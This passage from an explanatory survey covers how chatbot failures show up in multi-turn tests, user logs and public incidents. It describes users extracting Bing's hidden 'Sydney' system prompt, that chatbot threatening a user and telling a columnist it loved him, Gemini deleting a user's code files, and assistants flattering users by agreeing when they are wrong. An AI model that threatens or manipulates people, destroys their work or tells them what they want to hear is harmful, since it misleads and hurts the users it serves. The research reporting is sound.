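Current assistants can take in far more text than BlenderBot 2, but they can still lose track of a request that arrives in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into small pieces of information. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks when Jay will be ready for a snowball fight. Later messages say that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60 and, finally, that some melt. A model that answers before the last message will probably say three hours, and must then replace that with the correct answer, five hours.

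The language model GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, revealing at most one piece of the instruction per message. It selected the piece that best fitted the conversation and phrased it naturally. The instructions covered six tasks: writing Python code, querying databases, calling software functions, solving elementary math problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran each instruction ten times in each format.

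On average, scores were 39% lower when the request was spread over several messages than when it came all at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 97% to 68% on code and from 98% to 36% on function calls. Models kept 95% of their original performance when the researchers listed all the pieces in one message, so the split wording itself was not the main problem. The scoring even favoured the longer conversations, since a model could answer after every message and received the score of its best attempt.

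The researchers divided the loss into two parts. For the ten scores on each instruction, they defined

aptitude = 90th percentile

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is how well a model does on its good runs, and unreliability is the gap between its good and bad runs. When the request was spread out, average aptitude fell by 16% while unreliability rose by 112%, so the models could often still do the task, but much less consistently.

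These definitions make the loss of ability look small. Four of the six tasks have only two possible scores, 0 and 100. If a model solves an instruction in all ten runs, its aptitude is 100 and its unreliability is 0. If it solves it in only four, its aptitude is still 100, but its unreliability is also 100. The entire drop counts as lost reliability, even though the chance of success for a user who asks once has fallen from 100% to 40%.

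Laban and colleagues found that models often answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions and then built on their wrong answers. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others, perhaps because their longer replies contained more assumptions. Setting the temperature to 0 did not solve the problem, because a small difference in an early reply can still change the rest of the conversation.

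Repeating the user's information helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93% with complete instructions and 59% with split ones. It reached 77% when a final message restated everything and asked for another attempt. Since that message contained all the information, the remaining gap from 93% suggests that the earlier conversation lowered the score.

### The effect of the model's own replies

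In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took finished conversations, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write the final answer again. They left the user's messages unchanged.

Deleting all the model's old replies raised the average score by only 2.7 points out of 100 across 2,973 conversations with five models. Scores rose by 22 points on function calls but fell by 13 on code, where earlier drafts may have been useful. On the pass-or-fail tasks, 303 of 595 failed conversations became passes, and 195 of 1,329 successful ones became failures. Some of these reversals may have come from generating the answer again, since the models did not always repeat their results even at temperature 0. Still, deleting old replies in every conversation would clearly make some results worse as well as improving others.

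Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to misread intent rather than a loss of capability. They argue that training for helpfulness teaches models to guess what a typical user wants and offer a provisional answer. The simulated user does not correct a wrong guess, and the model treats the next message as approval. When the researchers added a second language model to rewrite the conversation as one complete request before the assistant answered, GPT-5.2's average on four tasks rose from 48.5% to 72.6%.

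That result supports their claim that models can do the tasks once the request is clear. It doesn't support their further claim that the conversation lacks the necessary information, so larger models and better training can't close the gap. By the last message, the user had supplied all of that information, and the rewriting model worked from only the conversation and a few general rules.

Training experiments also count against that claim. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), several models learned to handle requests split across messages and recovered 75–100% of the lost performance. All but the smallest also kept their performance on single messages. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) reports that rewarding models for waiting to answer until they have enough information also reduced the loss.

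### Results for newer models

The drop has probably shrunk in some recent models but has not disappeared. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes a new test by Laban's team on the same six tasks. The average drop was 33%, compared with 39% in the original study, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python code.

Li and colleagues tested newer models in September 2026. Spreading out the request lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 13.7 points, Grok 4.5's by 16.4, GPT-4o's by 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2's by 21.1 and Qwen3-14B's by 22.4. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 39%, because they are in points rather than percentages and count only the final answer. But GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original experiment and 19 in this one, so the new test appears to be milder. In the new test, GPT-5.6 Luna's loss was about 30% smaller than GPT-4o's.

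In the study by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 averaged 91% with complete instructions and 48.5% with split ones, a relative fall of 47%. The older and smaller GPT-4o-mini fell by 38% in the same test. Progress therefore seems to depend on the model and the task, not just on the release date.

The size of the drop also depends on what the user needs. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, studied factual questions that a system answers by first retrieving documents. Across ten language models, revealing a question piece by piece reduced answer quality by an average of 11.7% when the system searched with all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it searched with only the latest message. Some systems failed to find the right documents after the question was reworded, while others found them but did not combine the evidence correctly.

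### Single-turn tests and simulated users

A benchmark of single questions misses most of these failures, however many questions it contains. Each question starts a new conversation, so the chatbot can't ask again for information the user has already given or build on its own earlier mistake. A loop within one answer may lower the score, but testers can't distinguish it from an ordinary error by the score alone. If they run each question only once, they also can't measure how much the answers vary.

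Laban and colleagues argue that many multi-turn benchmarks overestimate how well models handle real conversations because each message is a task that the model can complete separately. Developers also can't estimate multi-turn performance by subtracting a standard amount from a single-turn score, because the loss varies. Of the five models that Li and colleagues tested in 2026, Grok 4.5 had the highest score on complete instructions, but GPT-5.6 Luna lost the least when the instructions were split. Among the retrieval methods that Handa and Azad compared, the one with the best single-turn results lost the most.

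Simulated users make longer tests practical, but they are unusually orderly. In the 2026 version of their paper, Laban and colleagues call their experiment a "stress test" rather than a measurement of natural conversation. Their simulated user always states the goal in the first message and eventually supplies every necessary detail. It never changes its mind, misunderstands a term or gives up. The researchers therefore think they probably underestimated the problem. They could also have overestimated it, since many real users would notice a wrong answer and correct it, or give several details at once. However, in a smaller experiment with two models, splitting a complex instruction into just two messages greatly increased unreliability.

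Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, compared simulated users with real users of Ash, a mental health chatbot. Most of the team work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. General models that had only been told to act as users did not show the negative and resistant behaviour of real ones, so they were poor at exposing the chatbot's failures. The team trained a simulator on up to 160,000 real sessions, then trained a second model to distinguish simulated conversations from real ones and used its output to improve the simulator's least convincing messages. After this training, the chatbot's failure rates with simulated and real users correlated strongly. But the method requires many real conversations, which the developer of a new chatbot won't have before release.

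## Records of conversations with real users

Once the public starts using a chatbot, its developer has a record of what people said and how it replied. These logs avoid a basic weakness of experiments because nobody told the users what to talk about or how long to stay. But the logs don't show whether a reply was good, so researchers have to rely on users' complaints, paid readers or a language model to judge. The choice among these can change the measured failure rate severalfold.

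### Chirpy Cardinal

Chirpy Cardinal was Stanford University's entry in the third Alexa Prize, which ran from December 2019 to June 2020. When Alexa users in the United States said "let's chat", Amazon connected them to one of the competing socialbots at random. They talked for as long as they liked and then rated the conversation from 1 to 5. The Stanford AI Lab reported on its blog that Chirpy Cardinal took second place, with an average rating of 3.6 and a median conversation length of 2 minutes 16 seconds.

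See and Manning (2021), in *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, studied the part of Chirpy Cardinal that used a language model. On personal subjects such as food, family and weekend plans, the chatbot asked a handwritten opening question and then replied with text from GPT-2. For each reply, it generated 20 candidates, removed any that reused a three-word sequence, and usually chose the longest remaining one that contained a question. The team kept these discussions short, at an average of 2.75 replies, because longer ones tended to go wrong.

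The logs contained 393,841 turns, each containing the discussion so far, the model's reply and the user's response. One team member checked a random sample of 100 replies for errors without seeing how the user had responded. In 22 cases, the user's last words were unclear even to the annotator, often because of background noise or faulty speech recognition. In 12, the user had already expressed dissatisfaction. The second column of figures leaves out both groups.

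| Error in the reply | All 100 replies | 69 replies to clear users who were not yet dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores what the user said | 20% | 14.5% |
| Refers to something nobody mentioned, or confuses itself with the user | 17% | 10.1% |
| Makes a strange or unfounded assumption | 15% | 17.4% |
| Asks for information the user has already given | 12% | 15.9% |
| Makes no clear sense | 12% | 7.2% |
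| Repeats itself | 6% | 4.3% |
| Insults someone | 1% | 1.4% |
| Any of these errors | 53% | 46.4% |

Noise explains some of the failures, but nearly half of the replies contained an error even when noise was not a problem. These errors had more to do with reasoning. In one example from the annotation guide, a user says they played with their sister, and the chatbot asks whether they have a sister.

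The 53% is based on only 100 replies, so its margin of error is about ten percentage points. A second annotator also labelled 122 examples. Agreement on whether a reply contained any error was 0.45 on a scale similar to kappa, rising to 0.68 when the user had been clear. Agreement on strange assumptions was only 0.17, so that row of the table mostly reflects one person's judgment.

### How users responded to errors

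Only 8 of the 53 errors (15%) drew an immediate sign of dissatisfaction. The true rate could plausibly be between 8% and 27%, but most users clearly carried on. Some even tried to help the chatbot, explaining that cleaning a room means "you pick things up and put them away". A classifier found dissatisfaction in 11.6% of all user turns, so an error may have raised the chance of a complaint only slightly. That comparison is rough because people labelled one set of turns and a program labelled the other. Both figures also count requests to stop as dissatisfaction, although contented users eventually make them too.

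To find out which errors bothered users most, See and Manning collected 100 more examples of each of eight kinds of dissatisfaction and estimated how strongly each error predicted each kind. Users tolerated repetition least. It significantly predicted six of the eight kinds, while no other error predicted more than two. In the fitted model, a repetitive reply nearly quadrupled the odds that the user would ask to stop.

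Yet users almost never complained about repetition. Remarks such as "you already said that" made up 0.03% of user turns, the lowest rate of the eight kinds, although the annotator found repetition in 6% of replies. A developer who counted only these complaints would have concluded that the chatbot hardly ever repeated itself. Users who heard it repeat itself were more likely to ask to change the subject or end the conversation.

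In 28% of complaints about repetition, the annotator found no error in the chatbot's reply. These users may have remembered something from earlier in the conversation, or from another team's chatbot that Amazon had connected them to on a different day.

Users who had already complained were more likely to criticise the chatbot, quit or become offensive after its next error. The team therefore trained a second model on the logs to predict which replies would displease users. In a blind comparison on 270 turns, an evaluator preferred this model's choice of reply 46% of the time and a randomly chosen reply 36% of the time. Most errors drew no reaction from users, but the reactions they did give contained enough information to improve the chatbot slightly.

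GPT-2 was small even by the standards of 2020, and Chirpy Cardinal's error rates are not a guide to those of current assistants.

### BlenderBot 3's tests and its launch

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on August 5, 2022. The chatbot used a language model with 175 billion parameters, could search the web and kept notes about each user. Before the launch, crowdworkers held 100 short conversations with each of several chatbots and marked every reply. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), the technical report, gives the results.

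| | First BlenderBot | BlenderBot 2 | BlenderBot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent replies | 87.0% | 83.0% | 85.8% |
| Knowledgeable replies | 14.7% | 22.9% | 46.4% |
| Factually incorrect replies | 5.1% | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| Final rating (1–5) | 4.32 | 4.11 | 4.45 |

Meta AI's public announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), reported that the new chatbot was twice as knowledgeable as BlenderBot 2, was rated 31% better overall on conversational tasks and was factually incorrect 47% less often. The last figure does not match the technical report, in which the error rate fell from 3.1% to 2.1%, or by about a third. Meta seems to have reversed the comparison, since the older chatbot's error rate was about 47% higher than the new one's.

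The announcement gave no figure for consistency, on which BlenderBot 3 did slightly worse than the first BlenderBot. Crowdworkers found about one reply in seven inconsistent. Meta did warn users that the chatbot was still "occasionally incorrect, inconsistent, and off-topic".

*Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) describes screenshots in which BlenderBot 3 repeated antisemitic stereotypes and said that Donald Trump was still president. *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’* (Meyer, 2022) reports that the chatbot claimed to be a Christian and, in other conversations, a plumber. Meyer also reports that it called Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "a good businessman" to one user and "too creepy and manipulative" to another.

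The chatbot gave these opinions to different users, so no single user necessarily saw a contradiction. The pre-launch tests evaluated conversations one at a time, so they could not have detected such inconsistencies. The chatbot claimed to be a plumber partly because Meta had designed it to play a human character.

Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, replied on August 8 that the offensive responses were painful to see but that public demonstrations were necessary to build better systems. She added that users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 messages as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off topic. Gary Marcus, a critic of the technology, told CNN that people should not take such systems seriously because the systems do not understand the world they talk about.

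The press reports and Pineau's figures are compatible. At a rate of 0.11%, 260,000 messages would include nearly 300 that users had flagged as inappropriate, which is more than enough for a week of news stories. Screenshots show that a failure can happen, but not how often, because people share them for being striking. Whether flags are a better measure of frequency depends on how many users report the inappropriate messages they see.

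### What the BlenderBot 3 logs contained

A year later, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the chatbot's first three and a half months. The analysis covered 227,637 conversations that users had agreed to share, with 2,762,243 messages from the chatbot, or about 12 per conversation. The researchers described around 30% of the participants as adversarial or toxic, meaning that they tried to trick the chatbot or sent it abuse. They counted a conversation as adversarial if a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of its messages, a threshold they acknowledged was fairly arbitrary, and 26% of conversations met this test.

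Crowdworkers judged a sample of about 13,000 messages from both sides. Three workers labelled each message, and the majority decided.

| Crowdworkers' verdict | Chatbot, all conversations | Chatbot, standard conversations | Chatbot, adversarial conversations | Users, all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad for any reason | 16.9% | 14.5% | 22.8% | 33.6% |
| Ignores the last message | 6.4% | 5.8% | 7.6% | 10.7% |
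| Nonsensical | 6.0% | 5.3% | 7.6% | 5.7% |
| Off topic | 2.1% | 1.7% | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| Repeats | 1.4% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Inappropriate | 1.1% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 10.3% |

Crowdworkers judged one reply in seven bad even in standard conversations, so hostile users account for only part of the problem. Offensive replies were four times as common in adversarial conversations as in standard ones, but nonsensical replies were less than one and a half times as common.

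The last column of the table provides a check on the crowdworkers' judgments. They called 5.7% of the users' own messages nonsensical, almost the same as the chatbot's 6.0%. Some users surely typed nonsense on purpose, but the rate was 4.8% even in standard conversations. Some of these messages probably made sense to the users who wrote them, so part of the chatbot's 6.0% may also reflect the crowdworkers' difficulty following the conversation.

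The form had no category for self-contradiction. If the chatbot changed its job or religion, a worker could mark the reply as nonsensical, or as good if they hadn't noticed the earlier claim. So although the logs are large, they can't show how often BlenderBot 3 contradicted itself, the failure that had amused the press.

The records also reflect the publicity. Before the launch, Meta recruited a small number of users through advertisements. They held far fewer adversarial conversations and talked much less about divisive politics or Meta than the visitors who came after the news stories, many of whom wanted to discuss Zuckerberg or provoke the chatbot. A developer who relied on the first group to predict the second would have underestimated the number of offensive replies, even though the chatbot was the same.

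### Users' flags and paid judgements

BlenderBot 3's users could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down beside any message and give a reason for disliking it. About 31% of them used the buttons at least once, which is a high rate for such buttons, and the site reminded them that their feedback would help research. They gave a thumbs-down to only 2.2% of messages. The table compares their flags with the crowdworkers' judgments. The users' menu had one option for both off-topic replies and replies that ignored them, so the table adds together the crowdworkers' figures for the two.

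| Problem | Messages flagged by users | Messages crowdworkers judged bad |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical | 1.04% | 6.0% |
| Off topic or ignores the user | 0.85% | 8.5% |
| Inappropriate | 0.10% | 1.1% |
| Any reason | 2.2% | 16.9% |

Users flagged nonsense about a sixth as often as crowdworkers found it, and the gap was wider for the other problems. The crowdworkers read only a sample of the messages. They also judged separate samples of messages that users had flagged, liked or left unrated. Scaling these separate samples up to the full logs suggests that users flagged only about 6% of the messages that crowdworkers would have judged bad.

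Users and crowdworkers also disagreed about which messages were bad. Crowdworkers approved of 53% of the messages that users had flagged as nonsensical and 46% of those flagged as inappropriate. Some users may have clicked carelessly or as a joke. Others knew what they had meant by their question and could see that the answer missed the point, which a stranger reading the transcript might not notice. Neither set of judgements gives the true failure rate, and users flagged too few messages to estimate it from their flags alone.

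### Conversations without a bad reply

A rate of 16.9% per message sounds tolerable until it is applied to a whole conversation. If each of 12 replies had an independent 16.9% chance of being bad, the probability that all 12 were good would be

P(no bad reply) = (1 − 0.169)¹² ≈ 0.11

Only about 11% of conversations would then be free of bad replies, and the average conversation would contain two.

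Bad replies clustered in certain conversations, however, so more conversations had none than if the errors had been independent. The chatbot did worse with some users than with others, a bad reply stayed in the text the model used to produce the next one, and confused or annoyed users were harder to answer well. If half of the conversations had a 5% error rate and the other half 28.8%, the overall rate would still be 16.9%, but about 28% of conversations would have no bad reply. Conversations also varied in length, and the short ones had fewer chances to go wrong.

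The real share was therefore probably well above 11%, but how far above can't be determined from the published figures. A chatbot that annoys nearly everyone once or twice can get the same message-level score as one that works for most people and fails completely for a few.

### Retraining on the logs

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to the public largely to collect data for improving it. In experiments with a smaller version, a classifier estimated that about 83% of the chatbot's replies were good before it was trained on user data. Training it to copy users' messages lowered that share to 79%, while training it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks alone raised it only to 85%.

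Xu and colleagues got the best results by training a classifier on the crowdworkers' labels, the clicks and some existing safety data, then using it to label the rest of the logs. They trained the chatbot to imitate the replies labelled good and avoid those labelled bad. For each word of a bad reply, training lowered the word's probability relative to another word to which the model gave a high probability. They then generated replies with the new version, labelled them and trained it again.

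After three rounds, crowdworkers rated 94.4% of replies from the full-sized version, BlenderBot 3x, as good, compared with 85.3% for the original. Nonsensical replies fell from 4.6% to 2.5%, and replies that ignored the user fell from 3.6% to 0.9%. If errors were independent, this improvement would raise the share of 12-reply conversations with no bad reply from about 15% to 50%.

The result may not carry over fully to live use. Both versions replied to moments from 213 existing conversations that contained nothing unsafe, so the new one did not have to continue a long conversation it had helped write. In 957 live conversations, users liked 3.5% of BlenderBot 3x's messages, compared with 2.1% of the original's, but dislikes fell only from 1.6% to 1.4%. Flags for nonsense and repetition rose slightly, though the numbers were too small to mean much. The logs did improve the chatbot, but mainly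 after Meta paid people to read a sample of them.

### Silence in the logs of current assistants

Users of current assistants report problems even less often. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined 40,000 conversation sessions with a major Chinese assistant, from users who had agreed to share their logs. Several of the researchers work for Tencent's Yuanbao assistant team. Users clicked "dislike" only 65 times, complained in words 199 times and dismissed the reply 187 times. But they repeated their previous request 10,337 times and rephrased it 4,773 times.

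Repeated requests are probably a much better sign of trouble than dislikes, but they are ambiguous. The researchers found them by looking for consecutive messages with very similar wording, then had a language model check the matches. A user who wants another joke may also type the same words again, so the 10,337 repeats are only possible failures.

*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a user's next message reveals about whether the chatbot's reply dissatisfied them. It used an existing set of 107 English conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Of 824 user messages, 17.8% followed such a reply. Several programs were used to identify these messages from their wording. Each program's score was the percentage of its picks that were right, averaged over different levels of strictness. Random guessing would score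 17.8%. The best program that saw only the user's message scored 33%, and GPT-5.1 scored 26%.

Users' words therefore contain only a little evidence of dissatisfaction. One dissatisfied user wrote "SHORTER". Another asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick and then wrote "5 more", which looks like enjoyment. The sample is small and the dataset dates from 2024, so it is better evidence of how people react than of how often current assistants disappoint them.

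People have several reasons not to complain. In the interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), inexperienced users said either that they had not known they could give feedback or that the chatbot had never asked for it. Others restarted the conversation or tried a different assistant instead. Professionals also rarely give feedback. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), 372 software developers used a coding assistant for nine weeks and rated only about 0.6% of its replies.

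### Failures that users do not mention

A much larger study, *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), tried to count the failures that users don't visibly react to. Potts and Sudhof analysed 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 in return for making their chats public. Language models first tagged each conversation with signals such as expressed frustration or an acknowledged correction. Claude Opus 4.6 then used the tags to decide whether the conversation had failed and whether the user had shown it.

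One study found a failure in 63% of conversations with real users. In 79% of the conversations with a failure, the user gave no open sign of a problem. In 12% the user did, and the other 9% were mixed. Common failures that users did not signal included confident wrong answers that the user accepted and plausible answers to a question the user had not asked. A monitoring system that relied on complaints would have missed most of the failures.

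The 63% probably overestimates how often people were let down. The most common type of silent failure was the "walkaway", in which the user leaves abruptly, but a user who got what they needed also leaves without a word. Most conversations had only one user message, so there was no later message in which to complain. Among conversations with more than one user message, the silent share of failures fell to 50%. Two language models assigned the same label in 94% of cases, though they could share a bias.

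Potts and Sudhof had four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer 2,000 of the old prompts. Failures were substantially rarer, which is good evidence of progress on single answers. Most failures were still silent, but largely because the test stopped after one reply and gave the user no chance to respond. A test with only one reply also can't show whether models now contradict themselves less.

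Language models have trouble spotting users' dissatisfaction too. Hong and colleagues gave 26 models 1,000 replies that had pleased users and 1,000 that had not. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89% of the good replies but only 62% of the bad ones. DeepSeek V3 recognised 12% of the bad ones. The researchers suggest that models look for factual errors, while users often dislike a reply because it is long-winded or insensitive. A model they trained on real feedback recognised 72% of the bad replies. A developer who uses an LLM judge without this training to make up for missing user complaints would still undercount failures.

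### Complaints that have faded and complaints that remain

No recent study has applied the categories from BlenderBot 3's logs to a current assistant, so any comparison over time is indirect. Incoherent replies and replies that ignored the user made up most of BlenderBot 3's bad messages, but neither is a leading complaint in the recent studies. Users also seem happier overall. By mid-2025, positive follow-up messages to ChatGPT were more than four times as common as negative ones and the balance was improving, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a summary of a large usage study. That ratio comes from an automatic classifier and covers only users who express a feeling.

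Chatbots now misunderstand users more often than they produce nonsense. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), users submitted 194 conversations, each with a rating and a note on how things had turned out. The researchers found a failure in 45 of them (23%). In 15 of these, the assistant had misread the request or turned it into a different one, and in 7 it had made a factual error. Conversations with misreadings averaged 2.8 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for those with factual errors and 4.5 for those with no failure. The researchers could identify most failures only by reading the user's note alongside the transcript. People chose which conversations to submit, so the 23% may not be typical.

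Users still have to ask repeatedly to get an answer, and how often may depend on the product. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) compared real conversations with Gemini and ChatGPT about money and health. The odds of a user having to prompt repeatedly were about four times as high with Gemini, and the odds of a clarification after a misunderstanding were two and a half to three times as high. The differences remained after the researchers controlled for the subject, the user's aim and features of the replies. But people had chosen their own assistant, so Gemini's users may have differed from ChatGPT's in ways the study did not measure.

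Invented facts remain a leading complaint. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked users of AI assistants what frustrated them, and the two most common themes in the 170 answers were hallucination and censorship (refusing or avoiding a request). Repetition was not in the top two, but it may still drive away some people who don't mention it, as it did with Chirpy Cardinal's users.

Excessive length is a newer complaint. Verbosity was the most common of the ten types of failure that Hong and colleagues identified in their test cases. In *Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026), people who held ten-minute voice conversations also complained of long-winded answers and robotic speech. They were paid participants in staged scenarios, so this is weaker evidence about public use, but it agrees with the logs. The first BlenderBot had won its tests partly because its developers forced it to write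 longer replies. Crowdworkers preferred those replies, but they read only a few short exchanges, far less than someone who uses an assistant every day.

Several people interviewed for *Feedback by Design* said that assistants lost track of the original goal in long conversations. This matches the experiments in which models did worse when a request was split across several messages, although the interviews can't show how common the problem is.

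Some of the same people said that assistants agreed with them even when they were wrong, and one was uncomfortable being told what they wanted to hear. Other users may enjoy the agreement and click thumbs-up, which matters if the developer trains on those clicks, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

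## Public failures and the developers' explanations

Logs show roughly how often ordinary conversations go wrong, but they rarely show why. After a public failure, the developer sometimes investigates and publishes the cause. These accounts are the best evidence of how a fault got past testing, because only the developer knows what it tested and what it changed. But developers are also defending their products, and outsiders can rarely check their explanations.

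### Bing Chat and "Sydney"

In 2016, Microsoft shut down its Twitter chatbot Tay after users got it to post racist messages. On February 7, 2023, the company opened a preview of a chat mode for its Bing search engine. The chatbot ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Its system prompt told it to identify itself as Bing Search and to keep its development code name, Sydney, secret. Users extracted both the name and the prompt within two days.

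With some users, the chatbot then behaved very unlike a search assistant. It threatened a man who had published its instructions, insisted to someone else that the year was still 2022, and told an editor at The Verge that it had murdered one of its developers. In a two-hour conversation, it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he did not love his wife. GeekWire reported that this "split personality" had unsettled Roose so much that he could not sleep.

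Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week, that the chatbot could become repetitive or take on an unintended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. It suggested this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft said the copying took a lot of prompting, so most people would not run into it.

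Both causes that Microsoft proposed fit later experiments, in which the character described in the system prompt weakened as the conversation grew longer, and models drifted when users pressed them to reflect on how they work. But Microsoft said only that it believed these were the causes, and it published no test of either. Neither cause explains the name Sydney. Most of the instructions in the system prompt began by calling the chatbot Sydney, so the name was in the model's input during every conversation, along with an instruction not to disclose it.

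Microsoft had received at least one warning. It had tested earlier versions in India, and in November 2022 a user posted an exchange on its support forum in which the user threatened to report Sydney and it replied that this was useless because no one would listen. The exchange is unverified, and a single complaint is easy to overlook. Feedback from the preview's first week was encouraging, with 71% of users giving the AI-written answers a thumbs-up, but that rating covered answers in general, so it could stay high while the longest chats went wrong. Microsoft told users that it could not improve such a product "solely in the lab".

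On February 17, Microsoft announced in another post, *The new Bing & Edge*, that it was limiting chats to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn was one question and one reply. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier conversation from the model's input. The company said that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. If Microsoft counted both sides' messages, 50 messages would be 25 turns. The trouble began at around 15 turns, so the share of conversations long enough to be at risk was probably higher than 1%.

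The limit kept users away from the failure but did not fix the model, and it also prevented long conversations that would have gone well. Four days later, after users asked for longer chats, Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. It eventually allowed 30 turns per session. In a statement that TipRanks quoted, Microsoft said it had imposed the first limits because of "a handful of cases".

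An update can also change how a chatbot behaves. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked the change to a new system prompt instruction not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI removed the instruction. In an apology quoted by Wccftech, the company blamed an update to code "upstream" of the chatbot and said the fault was independent of the language model. It said the update had been active for 16 hours and had left Grok easily influenced by users' posts, including hateful ones. If so, tests of the model alone would have missed the fault, because the surrounding software supplied the instructions and posts that the model was responding to.

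### Gemini's self-reproaching loop

In the summer of 2025, users of Google's Gemini posted screenshots in which it condemned itself while trying to fix their code. PC Gamer described one in which Gemini called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species and "all possible and impossible universes", then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times. In an earlier case, from June, Gemini told a user that it could no longer be trusted and deleted the code files it had created, according to Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug*.

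On August 7, Logan Kilpatrick, a Google product manager, called the problem an "annoying infinite looping bug" and said that the company was working on a fix. According to Windows Central, Google DeepMind also said that the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini's traffic and that updates had already reduced it. Neither statement gave a cause or mentioned pre-release test results.

"Looping bug" plausibly describes the 86 copies, since language models tend to give a sentence a higher probability each time they repeat it. It does not explain why the repeated sentence expressed self-reproach. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) investigated that question in *Gemma Needs Help*, using nine models that included Google's Gemini and its open-weight family, Gemma. They gave the models unsolvable number puzzles or ordinary questions, and rejected every answer with a message such as "No, that's not right.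 Try again." Claude Sonnet 4 scored 4,000 replies per model for expressed frustration, from 0 to 10.

More than 70% of eight-turn conversations with the largest Gemma model contained strong negative emotion (a score of at least 5), compared with less than 1% for models from other companies. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. When the opening questions came from real users' logs, no model reached 5 before the third turn, so a test of one or two turns would have found no strong negative emotion.

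The researchers also compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, by having each version complete replies that began neutrally. High frustration appeared in 2% of Gemma's continuations before this training and 6% after it, but in none from the trained assistants of two other model families. This suggests that something in Gemma's later training encouraged the behaviour.

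Reassuring messages helped, as some Gemini users had suggested. They cut Gemma's average frustration score in three-turn conversations from 4.3 to 2, though 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or more. Further training worked much better. The team trained Gemma on 280 pairs of replies, each with one calm and one frustrated, to prefer the calm one. The share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%, with no loss on math or reasoning tests.

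This is good evidence that self-reproach under pressure was a real tendency in Google's models, but it does not fully explain the public incident. Gemini 2.5 Flash apologised extravagantly in the tests but did not break down into incoherent text, as Gemma sometimes did. The training experiments used only Gemma, so they do not show where Gemini's behaviour came from. Two of the three researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Google, and an Anthropic model graded the replies. However, an OpenAI model's scores were within one point of the Anthropic model's on 78% of a sample.

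Google's updates did not end looping. In *Gemini repeats itself, sometimes in infinite loops*, a post on Google's developer forum, a Google employee reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro often rewrote the same sentences after reading a folder of documents, and sometimes did not stop. The employee said that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025, handled the same prompt well, which means the post was written after Google's statement. The post describes a single program and does not mention self-reproach, so it may concern a different fault.

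### Faults in the serving software

A mistake in the serving software can ruin a chatbot's replies even though the trained network has not changed.

On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began sending some users nonsense. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* quotes a reply that began "Would it glad your clickies". OpenAI's status report *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the fault to an update meant to improve the user experience. A model handles words as numbers, and the new software picked slightly wrong numbers on certain configurations of graphics chips. Neighbouring numbers can stand for unrelated words, so a small error could produce gibberish.

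Anyone who received such a reply could see that something was wrong. OpenAI identified the issue within seven minutes of announcing an investigation and declared the service normal less than eight hours later. Its report does not give the share of users affected or describe how it had tested the update.

Anthropic's problems in the late summer of 2025 were much harder to identify. Users began complaining about Claude in early August, but the company could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating late that month and found three overlapping faults, which it described in September in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

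| Fault | Models affected | Effect | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|
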